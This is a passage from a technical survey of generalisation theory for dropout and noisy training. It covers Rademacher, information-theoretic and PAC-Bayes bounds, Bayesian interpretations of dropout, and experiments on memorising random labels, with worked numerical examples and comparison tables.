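At $p = 0.5$ the last factor is 1/4 for three hidden layers and 1/16 for seven, which is the exponential decrease with depth that the paper claims. If dropout removes both units and individual weights, the exponent doubles. Wan and colleagues' earlier bound falls only in proportion to $1-p$. Zhai and Wang published another bound of this type in 2018. According to Arora and colleagues, it also limits the norms of the weights and decreases with the dropout rate.

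The exponential reduction in Gao and Zhou's bound comes from holding the weight limits fixed while dropout weakens the signal. Their masks are 0 or 1, without the division by $1-p$, so the signal shrinks at every layer. If the weights grow to compensate, the limits have to grow too, and the advantage disappears. With the division, the outputs of a ReLU network without biases grow by a factor of $(1-p)^{-(k+1)}$, and the last factor of the bound becomes $(1-p)^{-(k+1)/2}$. For three hidden layers and $p = 0.5$, dropout then multiplies the bound by 4 instead of by 1/4.

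The proof also has a gap. Each unit has its own sequence of $n$ masks, one per example, but at each hidden layer the proof replaces the whole layer by its most useful unit and treats every unit as if it had the same masks. In a wide enough layer, some unit will by chance be on exactly for the examples with $\sigma_i = +1$, and the complexity then doesn't shrink with $n$. This requires a number of units exponential in $n$, so at realistic widths, repairing the proof would probably loosen the bound only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the width.

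The theorem bounds the risk of the noisy network, but the full network makes the predictions. With squared loss and dropout only on the last hidden layer, the noisy network's risk is never below the full network's, so the bound also holds for the full network. Helmbold and Long showed that noise in earlier layers can make the explicit penalty negative, in which case this argument fails.

### Measuring risk against the dropout loss

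Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Dropout Training, Data-dependent Regularization, and Generalization Bounds*, assume bounded outputs but no limit on the weights. They manage this by bounding a different quantity, the distance from the population risk to the average training loss under noise:

$$L_D(w) - \big(L_S(w) + P(w)\big).$$

Their method needs noise that leaves the network's average output unchanged. Ordinary dropout below a ReLU doesn't have this property, so they propose a variant called truthful dropout, which removes individual weights and computes each hidden layer in three steps.

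1. Compute the output $u_j$ of every unit in the full network, without noise.
2. Compute the output $\tilde z_j$ from the noisy layer below, with random weights removed and the remaining ones divided by $1-p$.
3. Pass on either $\tilde z_j$ or its mirror image $2u_j - \tilde z_j$, each with probability 1/2.

If the clean output is 3 and the noisy one is 4, the unit passes on 4 or 2, which average to 3. This requires a second forward pass and can make a ReLU unit's output negative. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, truthful dropout did about as well as ordinary dropout.

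With squared loss, the penalty $P(w)$ is then exactly the variance of the output, averaged over the training inputs. The proof uses this variance in place of a weight limit, through what the paper calls an offset Rademacher complexity:

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma_i f(x_i) - V(f, x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $V(f,x_i)$ is proportional to the variance of $f$'s output at $x_i$ under the noise. A simple case shows why this works. Take one function, multiply it by a number $t$, and suppose that its correlation with the random signs is $tc$, where $c$ is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. Without the offset, a large $t$ makes the complexity as large as one likes. With an offset of $t^2v$, the largest possible value is

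$$\max_t\,(tc - t^2v) = \frac{c^2}{4v} \approx \frac{1}{4vn}.$$

The result is finite without any limit on $t$ and falls like $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. Since $v$ is proportional to $p/(1-p)$ when the noise acts on a single layer, a higher dropout rate makes this term smaller. The full bound has a second term because the variance could be small on the training inputs but large elsewhere.

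The general theorem covers networks of any depth, but Mou and colleagues work out the size of the bound only for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For these networks, the bound falls like $1/n$ whatever the data distribution. In the worst case it scales with the number of parameters, which makes it useless for a network with many more parameters than examples, but it can be much smaller if the data have a simple geometric structure.

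In the published version of their paper, Arora and colleagues object that this isn't a bound on the generalisation gap. The penalty $P(w)$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so the gap is guaranteed to fall like $1/\sqrt n$ only if the dropout rate does too. They are right about the gap, but a low dropout loss still guarantees a low population risk, which is what matters when the network is used. The penalty can also be small at an ordinary dropout rate. If 1,000 hidden units contribute equally to an output of typical size 1, dropout on that layer at $p = 0.5$ has a penalty of about 0.001.

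### A bound from the penalty and the data

Arora and colleagues bound the usual gap without limiting the weights. Their network has one hidden layer of $N$ ReLU units and a single output, with dropout on the hidden layer and squared loss. Let $v_j$ be the incoming weights of unit $j$, $u_j$ its outgoing weight and $a_j$ the root mean square of its output over the data distribution. They consider all networks with

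$$\sum_{j=1}^N |u_j|\,a_j \le \alpha.$$

The expected explicit penalty controls this sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big(\sum_j|u_j|\,a_j\Big)^2 \le N\sum_j u_j^2a_j^2 = N\,\frac{1-p}{p}\,P(w),$$

so $\alpha = \sqrt{N(1-p)P(w)/p}$ is always large enough. The dropout rate enters the theory only here: for a given penalty, a higher $p$ means a smaller $\alpha$. The inequality is tight when all units contribute equally, and networks that Arora and colleagues trained at higher dropout rates came closer to that.

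The paper gives an example in which the penalty is small but the weights are very large. The input is $(1, 0)$ with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise one of two other points on the unit circle, both with a slightly negative first coordinate. A unit with weights $(1/\sqrt\epsilon, 0)$ is active only when the input is $(1, 0)$. It then outputs $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, so its mean squared output is 1. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the weight vector has length 100.

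To exclude such distributions, Arora and colleagues introduce a condition called retentivity. A distribution is $\beta$-retentive if every vector $v$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)^2\big] \ge \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot x)^2\big].$$

In other words, the ReLU keeps at least a share $\beta$ of the mean square signal in every direction. Replacing $v$ by $-v$ swaps the part that the ReLU keeps with the part it removes, so $\beta$ can't exceed 1/2. Distributions that are symmetric around zero reach this value. In the example above, the ReLU keeps only a share $\epsilon$ in the direction $(-1, 0)$.

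The proof then has four main steps.

1. Write each unit's contribution as $u_ja_j$ times a rescaled unit whose output has mean square 1. The weights $|u_j|a_j$ sum to at most $\alpha$, so the network can match random signs at most $\alpha$ times as well as the best single rescaled unit.
2. Use retentivity. If the unit's output has mean square at most 1, then $\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot x)^2] \le 1/\beta$.
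3. Drop the ReLU. It never increases the distance between two numbers, so a standard lemma guarantees that the complexity without it is at least as large. Because a unit can enter with either sign, the bound also needs a factor of 2.
4. Bound the linear functions that remain. After a change of coordinates that makes the inputs uncorrelated with mean square 1, an input has mean squared length $d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions that the inputs span. The calculation for networks without a hidden layer then applies.

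The resulting bound is $R \le 2\alpha\sqrt{d/(\beta n)}$. The proof works because it measures weights by their effect on the data rather than by their length, so the long weight vector in the example does not by itself loosen the bound.

This complexity bound is close to the best possible. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, pairs of hidden units can compute any linear function exactly. The class therefore contains all linear functions up to a certain size, and their complexity alone is of order $\alpha\sqrt{d/n}$. A better proof could improve only the constant and the factor $1/\sqrt\beta$.

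### What the bound gives for real data

For labels between $-1$ and 1 and outputs clipped to the same range, the complexity bound leads to the following guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies, up to a small fluctuation in the middle term,

$$L_D \le L_S + 16\,\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d}{\beta n}} + 12\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The constants 16 and 12 are the same in the preprint and in the published version. For a dataset the size of MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, and with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the main term is

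$$16\,\sqrt{\frac{784}{0.5\times60{,}000}} \approx 2.59.$$

The last term adds about 0.07 at 95% confidence. The bound isn't strictly vacuous, because the clipped squared loss can be as large as 4. But when the labels are $\pm1$, a network that always outputs 0 has a risk of 1, which is lower than the bound. Reducing the main term to 1 would take about 400,000 examples.

Choosing a better $p$ does not make the bound useful either. The root mean square of the network's output is at most the sum of its units' contributions, which is at most $\alpha$. A network that correctly outputs $\pm1$ everywhere therefore has $\alpha \ge 1$, whatever the dropout rate and however its weights were obtained, so 2.59 is the best case for the bound.

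For images the bound can be infinite. Pixel values are never negative, so a unit whose weights are all negative is never active, which makes $\beta = 0$. Arora and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each training image by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, which makes the distribution symmetric and raises $\beta$ to 1/2. Real images make up only half of the new distribution, so the risk on them can be twice the average. The training loss in the bound therefore doubles, and the main term becomes $46\,\alpha\sqrt{d/n}$. In the same example this term is about 5.3, which is above 4, so this version of the bound is vacuous.

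The theory ranks networks better than it predicts their error. Arora and colleagues trained networks of various widths to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.75, and all classified the training set perfectly. At every width, a higher dropout rate gave a smaller generalisation gap, and networks with a smaller $\alpha/\sqrt n$ had smaller gaps. This is encouraging, though dropout could lower both $\alpha/\sqrt n$ and the gap without one explaining the other.

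### Film ratings

The same approach yields a bound for matrix factorisation, where dropout penalises a weighted nuclear norm. Let $\alpha$ now be a limit on the square of that norm, $d$ the larger dimension of the ratings table and $n$ the number of observed ratings, scaled to lie between $-1$ and 1. Then

$$L_D \le L_S + 8\,\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\,d\ln d + \frac14\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The theorem assumes that the user and film of each rating are sampled independently, and that no combination is too rare. For MovieLens, which has about 10 million ratings from 72,000 users, the second term is about 3.2 with $\alpha = 1$, again out of a possible 4. This figure is uncertain because the proof uses an earlier complexity bound with an unspecified constant and treats that constant as 1.

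On MovieLens, dropout lowered the test error by less than 0.08, which is much too small a change for such a bound to reveal. In runs with 70 hidden units, raising the dropout rate increased the training error and narrowed the gap between training and test error, as the theory predicts, and $p = 0.3$ gave the best balance.

### Loss derivatives in linear models

Wei and colleagues prove a bound meant to support the particular form of dropout's penalty, which depends on how sharply the loss curves as the scores change. It covers linear classifiers with cross-entropy loss, cut off at some maximum $B$. Let $A$ be a limit on the summed lengths of the classes' weight vectors. Let $\mu$ be the average length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and $\nu$ the average trace of the corresponding Hessian, both measured on the training set. Up to constants, the population risk exceeds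 1.01 times the training loss by at most

$$\frac{(A\mu)^{2/3}(\theta B)^{1/3}}{n^{1/3}} + \frac{A\sqrt{B\nu\theta}}{\sqrt n}$$

plus terms that fall roughly like $1/n$. The factor $\theta$ is the largest squared length of an input times $\ln^3(nc)$, where $c$ is the number of classes.

Both derivatives are small when the model is confident and correct. With two classes, raising the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.99 on every example reduces $\mu$ from 0.57 to 0.014, which makes the first term about 12 times smaller. The second term becomes about 5 times smaller. Large weights can therefore be harmless if they produce confident, correct predictions, whereas earlier bounds for this setting grow with the size of the weights regardless of the predictions.

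The dropout rate doesn't appear in this bound, and the theorem applies equally to classifiers trained without dropout. Wei and colleagues also don't prove that dropout makes $\mu$ and $\nu$ small. The result makes their penalty look sensible, but the experiments on language models are much stronger evidence for it. In those experiments, removing the loss Hessian eliminated about two thirds of the penalty's benefit.

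### A guarantee for the training algorithm

All the bounds so far apply to any weights that meet certain conditions, but they do not show whether dropout training finds weights with a low loss. Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, answer this question for two-layer ReLU classifiers that are wide enough. They analyse the training updates under the logistic loss, with a new example and a new dropout mask for each update.

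In a very wide network, each unit's weights need to move only slightly from their random starting values, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. If a unit starts with weights $z$, the gradient of its output with respect to those weights is $x$ when $z\cdot x > 0$ and zero otherwise. Mianjy and Arora assume that a linear classifier can separate the classes using these gradients as features. More precisely, there must be a function $\psi$ that assigns to each $z$ a vector of length at most 1, such that

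$$y\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\psi(z)\cdot x\;\mathbf 1\{z\cdot x>0\}\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

for every possible example $(x, y)$ with $y = \pm1$. The number $\gamma$ is the margin. The condition rules out noisy labels, because the same input can't satisfy it with both labels.

Under this assumption, dropout training reaches a misclassification error of at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon$. Each step uses a new example, so with $n$ examples the bound on the error is of order $1/n$. This is better than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the Rademacher bounds, although the strong assumption about the data makes it easier to achieve. The order of the rate doesn't depend on $p$.

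Mianjy and Arora also show that dropout training implicitly compresses the network. At least one of the thinned networks sampled during training generalises as well as the full network, and at $p = 0.5$ such a thinned network has about half the units.

The theorem does little to explain why dropout helps. It extends existing guarantees for gradient descent without dropout, using the main ideas of their proofs. It shows that a wide network can still learn when dropout switches off units. But its setting has clean labels and fresh examples at every step, so dropout has little overfitting to prevent.

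### The theorems compared

None of these papers derives a lower bound on the risk of training without dropout, so none can prove that dropout has an advantage. The table also includes the bound for long documents by Wager, Fithian and colleagues.

| Theorem | Hidden layers | Main assumptions | Does it show dropout beating no dropout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues; Zhai and Wang | Several | Bounded weights | No, it compares upper bounds |
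| Gao and Zhou | Any number | Bounded weights, masks without rescaling | No, and with rescaling the bound grows with $p$ |
| Wager, Fithian and colleagues | None | Long documents from a topic model | No, it improves an upper bound |
| Mou and colleagues | One | Bounded outputs, truthful dropout | No, it compares the risk with the dropout loss |
| Arora and colleagues, ratings | One, linear | Independent sampling of users and films, small penalty | No, the bound is too loose |
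| Arora and colleagues, ReLU | One | Retentive inputs, small penalty | No, it covers any network with a small $\alpha$ |
| Wei and colleagues | None | Bounded weights, small loss derivatives | No, $p$ doesn't appear |
| Mianjy and Arora | One, wide | Classes separable with a margin | No, similar guarantees hold without dropout |

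## Do bounds improve when the trained weights are treated as random?

When the trained weights are treated as random, the bounds depend on how much information the weights contain about the training data, instead of on everything the network could compute. Some of these bounds are non-vacuous, but when the noise is actually present during training, the proofs require far more of it than practitioners add. The corresponding bounds for dropout apply to a network that keeps drawing random weights when it predicts, not to the full network.

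### Information as a limit on overfitting

An algorithm that picks its weights without looking at the data can't overfit, because its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its population risk. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extend this to algorithms that look only a little. Let $S$ be the training set and $W$ the final weights. Their mutual information is

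$$I(S;W) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{W|S}\,\|\,P_W)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q}{P}\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the weights that training produces from one particular dataset with those it produces over all datasets. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L_D(W) - L_S(W)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

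The proof compares the real pair $(S, W)$ with a pair whose weights come from an unrelated dataset, for which the average gap is zero. A standard inequality limits how much the dependence between $S$ and $W$ can change that average, so the average gap is at most $I/\lambda + \lambda/(8n)$ for every $\lambda > 0$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{8nI}$ minimises this expression and gives the bound.

Suppose training only selects one of 1,000 networks fixed in advance. The mutual information between the weights and the dataset is then at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, and with 50,000 examples the average gap is at most 0.8 percentage points. Ordinary training selects from a continuum, and without noise the exact values of the weights can reveal the whole dataset. The mutual information can then be infinite, in which case the bound gives no guarantee.

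### How noise limits what each step learns

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to every weight at every step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t g_t + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim N(0, \sigma_t^2 I_d),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. This is gradient noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t/\eta_t$. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bound its information step by step, assuming that no gradient is longer than $L$ and that the choice of batches doesn't depend on the weights.

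1. The final weights can't contain more information about the data than the whole sequence $W_1, \dots, W_T$.
2. The information in the sequence is the sum of what each step adds, given the weights before it.
3. Given $W_{t-1}$, the data affect $W_t$ only through $\eta_tg_t$, a signal of length at most $\eta_tL$ hidden in Gaussian noise. Such a step adds at most
$$\frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{d\,\sigma_t^2}\Big) \le \frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$
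4. Adding up the steps and inserting the total into Xu and Raginsky's bound gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,
$$|\text{average gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{\sigma_t^2}}.$$

The loss doesn't have to be convex, and the number of weights has dropped out.

### The price in noise

Take 10,000 steps with learning rate 0.1, gradients of length at most 1, noise of 0.1 per weight and 50,000 examples. Each step adds at most half a unit of information, and the bound is

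$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000}{4\times50{,}000}} \approx 0.22.$$

This is less useful than it looks because the noise is much larger than the gradient steps. In a network with a million weights, each noise vector has length about $0.1\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$, while each gradient step has length at most 0.1. Over the whole run, the noise adds up to a length of about 10,000, while the gradient steps could add up to at most 1,000, even if they all pointed the same way.

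Reducing the noise doesn't solve the problem, because the bound is proportional to $1/\sigma$. The bound reaches 1, and so becomes vacuous, when the noise per weight falls to 0.022. Even then, each noise vector is more than 200 times as long as the largest possible gradient step.

Whether this much noise ruins training depends on the loss surface. To second order, one draw of noise raises the loss on average by $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the trace of the Hessian. In the example, the trace must be below 20, an average of 0.00002 per weight, to keep the rise below 0.1. For convex losses, Pensia and colleagues also bound how far the training loss stays above its minimum. The noise contributes $d\sigma^2/(2\eta)$ to that bound, which is 50,000 here, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

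The gradient noise that practitioners have used is much weaker. With the shrinking noise schedule of Neelakantan and colleagues, the learning rate cancels out of the bound. For the same number of steps and examples, and with gradients clipped to length 1, the bound is vacuous at both their weakest setting ($c = 0.01$), where it is about 23, and their strongest ($c = 1$), where it is about 2.3.

### A limit that no choice of noise avoids

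Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves that the conflict extends beyond SGLD. The proof uses the simple learning problem of finding the $w$ that minimises the average of $\|w-z\|^2$, where $z$ is a random vector with entries $\pm1/\sqrt d$. The solution is the mean of $z$.

Any algorithm that gets within about $1/n$ of the minimum training loss also gets within about $1/n$ of the minimum risk, in any number of dimensions. But every such algorithm has some data distribution on which its output carries information of order at least $d/n$ about the training data. The mutual-information bound is then of order at least $\sqrt d/n$, which is $\sqrt d$ times too large. With a million dimensions, that is a factor of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

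The result holds for every algorithm, so a better noise schedule can't avoid it. According to Livni, the noise either makes the algorithm diverge or is too small to remove enough information. The failure comes from the method of proof, since a standard Rademacher bound handles the same problem without depending on $d$. The result is also worst-case, so the information may be much lower on the data people actually use.

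### Counting only the surprising part of a gradient

In Pensia and colleagues' bound, every step adds a term that depends on the largest gradient that could occur. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) set one example aside, predict each update from the other $n-1$, and use the difference between the predicted and actual gradients instead. If the batch doesn't contain the chosen example, the prediction is exact and the step adds nothing to the bound. With batches of 100 from 50,000 examples, this is true of 99.8% of steps.

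In experiments by Negrea and colleagues, the squared differences were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient lengths in an earlier bound. Since the bound takes the square root of these quantities, this alone tightens it by a factor of 10 to 100. The new bound also stayed non-vacuous for many more passes over the data. However, it is tightest for small learning rates and strong noise, and they warn that very low training error would be hard to reach under those conditions.

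### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, remove the noise from training altogether. The algorithm runs as usual, and only the proof adds Gaussian noise to its path. The gradients still come from the clean weights, so the imaginary noise never disturbs training. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

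$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}[V_t+\Gamma_t]}\;+\;\big|\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{fresh}}-\Delta_{\text{train}}]\big|.$$

$V_t$ is the mean squared distance between the batch gradient and the gradient of the population risk. $\Gamma_t$ measures how much the population gradient changes when the accumulated noise moves the weights. The last term accounts for returning to the clean network. It is the difference between how much the noise at the end of training changes the loss on fresh data and how much it changes the loss on the training data, and it is small at a flat minimum.

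Stronger imaginary noise shrinks the first part and enlarges the last. The bound holds for every noise schedule fixed in advance, so nobody has to tune the noise. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) points out that $V_t$ includes bias as well as variance, because once training has begun to fit its examples, their gradients are biased relative to the population gradient.

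The theorem's bound again depends on the number of weights, because noise on more weights changes the loss more. For smooth losses and a single pass over the data in small batches, Neu and colleagues get a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, and only with a learning rate of order $1/n$. The bound also improves with larger batches, although these tend to give worse results in practice. Neu and colleagues say their analysis doesn't explain why stochastic gradient descent finds solutions that generalise.

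### A bound that uses flatness

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report by far the tightest bounds in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*. At each setting, they trained six copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with about 10,000 images per copy. As the batch size fell, the true generalisation gap also fell, but an earlier refinement of Neu and colleagues' bound rose. The new bound followed the true gap and was only a few per cent above it.

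The main change lets the proof move the final weights $W$ to a nearby point $W'$ that depends on the whole training run, including the data. This move pulls the weights from different runs towards their common average, mainly along flat directions, where it hardly changes the loss. The imaginary noise then has much less variation between runs to mask. The part of the bound that measures variation along the training path fell from about 1 to $10^{-2}$ when the proof summed the updates before measuring them, and to $10^{-8}$ with the move to $W'$.

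In exchange, the bound gains a penalty for the move, which from its definition equals

$$\text{average gap at } W \;-\; \text{average gap at } W'.$$

At the setting that gave the close match, $W'$ is almost exactly the average of the final weights over training sets. That average doesn't depend on any particular training set, so its expected gap is zero, and the penalty is the same gap that the theorem was supposed to bound. Peng and colleagues estimate this penalty on held-out images. Agreement to within a few per cent is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, because the calculation comes close to measuring the gap directly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the information-theoretic terms nearly vanish and that the bound's major limitation is its dependence on population gradients.

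The older bounds also had numerical problems. Their best imaginary noise was strong, with a standard deviation of around 0.4 per weight after 10,000 steps. When Peng and colleagues used curvature measured on fresh data, the second-order approximation of the last term drove the estimated bound to minus infinity.

The move to $W'$ is more valuable as theory. For gradient descent on convex problems of the kind Livni considers, the trained weights may carry a lot of information, but they lie close to weights that carry little, so using $W'$ recovers the correct $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

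### PAC-Bayes bounds and dropout

Mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution, so nobody can compute it from a training set. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by comparing the trained weights with a distribution $P$ chosen before seeing the data, called the prior. Training then produces a second distribution $Q$, the posterior. In the version that McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, uses, any fixed $\lambda > 1/2$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $Q$ at once,

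$$L_D(Q) \le \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}}\Big(L_S(Q) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac1\delta\Big)\Big).$$

The loss again lies between 0 and 1. $L_D(Q)$ and $L_S(Q)$ are the risk and training loss of a randomised predictor that draws new weights from $Q$ for every prediction.

For dropout, McAllester's posterior sets each weight to 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise to $\theta_i$ plus standard normal noise. The prior does the same with every $\theta_i = 0$. The masks have the same distribution in both, so they cancel in the divergence. Each kept weight contributes $\theta_i^2/2$, and dropout keeps a share $1-p$ of them:

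$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1-p}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

At $p = 0.5$, dropout halves the complexity cost compared with no dropout. As with Gao and Zhou's Rademacher bound, the saving comes from leaving out the division by $1-p$. In terms of the average weights $v = (1-p)\theta$, the cost is $\|v\|^2/(2(1-p))$, so for a given $v$, dropout at $p = 0.5$ doubles the cost. (The tutorial's warning that the training loss will be large when the dropout rate is very small must be meant for a very large rate.)

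The Gaussian noise can also be large compared with the weights. With zero training loss and the best choice, $\lambda = 1$, the bound is about $(1-p)\|\theta\|^2/n$. For a million weights, 50,000 examples and $p = 0.5$, it is below 1 only if the root mean square of the $\theta_i$ is below 0.32. The noise has standard deviation 1, so it is then over three times as large as a typical weight, and the network must still fit the data.

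A guarantee for randomly drawn weights also does not automatically apply to the full network. It does carry over for a linear two-class rule with only Gaussian noise, but the bound on the error doubles, because whenever the average weights misclassify an input, at least half of the random draws do too. This argument fails with dropout masks or hidden layers.

These problems don't rule out PAC-Bayes in general. Peng and colleagues credit it with the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network, which Dziugaite and Roy published in 2017. Later work on dropout has also changed the posterior. McAllester's adds independent Gaussian noise to each weight, while *Weight Expansion* (2022) allows the noise on different weights to be correlated.

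### When the weights really are noisy

In some uses the randomised predictor is the one that matters. Analog chips, which store weights as physical conductances, can't avoid small random errors in them. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound for this case. If training uses stronger noise than the chip produces, $\sigma_{\text{train}} > \sigma_{\text{test}}$, then with high probability

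$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_D(w+\varepsilon_{\text{test}})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[L_S(w+\varepsilon_{\text{train}})\big] + h\Big(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\Big),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. The theorem assumes that both noises are small and that noise raises the population risk. More training noise increases the first term and decreases the second, so the bound can be lowest when training is noisier than use. The statement doesn't specify $h$, so it predicts a direction, not an error rate.

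Their experiments support the prediction. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with noise levels relative to the largest weight in each filter.

| Training noise | No noise in use | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.02 | 78.9% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

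Training with noise stronger than the test noise clearly helps when the test noise is strong, but at a noise level of 0.02 the advantage over matched noise is negligible. On this task, training with weight noise made the network robust to weight noise, but every amount of it lowered accuracy in the column without test noise, which is the most relevant to regularisation.

### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

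A Bayesian neural network also has a prior and a posterior, but the posterior is no longer a free choice. Bayes' rule determines it from the prior and the data. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a large network, so variational inference looks for the closest match $Q$ within a simpler family by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[\ln P(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs}, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

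*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets dropout training in this way, with $Q$ as the distribution of the weights under random masks. The dropout loss estimates the first term with one mask at a time, and weight decay approximates the second. The paper shows that a network of any depth with dropout before every layer of weights corresponds to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, an established Bayesian model. This correspondence is the justification for measuring uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout.

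Ian Osband objected in 2016 that this uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Linear regression with one feature shows the problem. The dropout solution is $(1-p)\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}}$, so a masked prediction is either 0 or $x\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}}$, with variance

$$p(1-p)\,x^2\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}}^2.$$

If $x = 1$, $\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}} = 2$ and $p = 0.5$, the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the number of training examples, $n$. Under a true posterior, the standard deviation would shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Lowering the dropout rate as the dataset grows could correct this, but ordinary dropout keeps the rate fixed.

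Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that dropout gives positive probability to weights that are exactly zero, an event that has probability zero under a Gaussian prior and hence under the true posterior. The divergence between $Q$ and the posterior is then undefined, so $Q$ can't be the closest match in the usual sense. Gal and Ghahramani had proposed adding a little noise or rounding the weights, but Hron and colleagues show that both remedies lead, in the limit, to a different objective, which they call quasi-KL. McAllester's bound doesn't have this problem, because its prior uses the same masks as $Q$.

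Kingma and colleagues' Bayesian version of Gaussian dropout uses a prior density proportional to $1/|w|$. The integral of this density near zero is infinite, so the posterior generally doesn't exist. Cutting off the prior's range doesn't solve the problem, because the result can depend on how the cut-offs widen. In logistic regression with a single observation, the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity. Hron and colleagues conclude that the method is better understood as maximum likelihood with a penalty. It may still predict well, but its uncertainty estimates don't have their usual Bayesian meaning.

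Gal and Ghahramani measured considerably better predictive likelihoods and errors than earlier methods achieved, so the estimates can be useful without an exact derivation. But even an exact Bayesian interpretation wouldn't bound the population risk. Bayesian uncertainty is correct only if the prior and the model are correct, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior, though a poor prior makes it loose.

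## Why is it hard to prove that noise improves generalisation?

A proof that noise helps has to show that training with noise reaches a low population risk and that training without it does not. The first is hard to show with the usual tools because large networks can memorise random labels, with or without dropout. For the second, researchers have proved lower bounds on the risk of training without noise only in a few artificial settings. Most theorems also simplify how dropout is used, by assuming small noise or leaving out the other regularisers that practitioners combine with it.

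### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of standard image datasets with random ones, so that the images and labels had no relationship to learn. Several networks still fitted all or nearly all of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with the same training settings as before. The researchers also switched regularisers on and off on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table shows how often the network's first choice was correct. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

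| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | no | no | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.8% | 0.1% |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.2% | 0.1% |
| True | no | no | no | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.6% | 67.2% |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.3% | 73.0% |
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.2% | 77.8% |

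With dropout and weight decay both on, the network still memorised 91% of more than a million random labels. (A higher dropout rate would presumably make this harder, and one older network failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 once weight decay was on.)

A generalisation bound that ignores the labels depends only on the network, the training algorithm and the images, so it has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels and dropout, the gap between training and test accuracy was 91 points, so the bound must be at least that large. This makes it too loose to be useful for true labels, where the gap was 14 points with the same regularisers and augmentation. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are among those with this problem.

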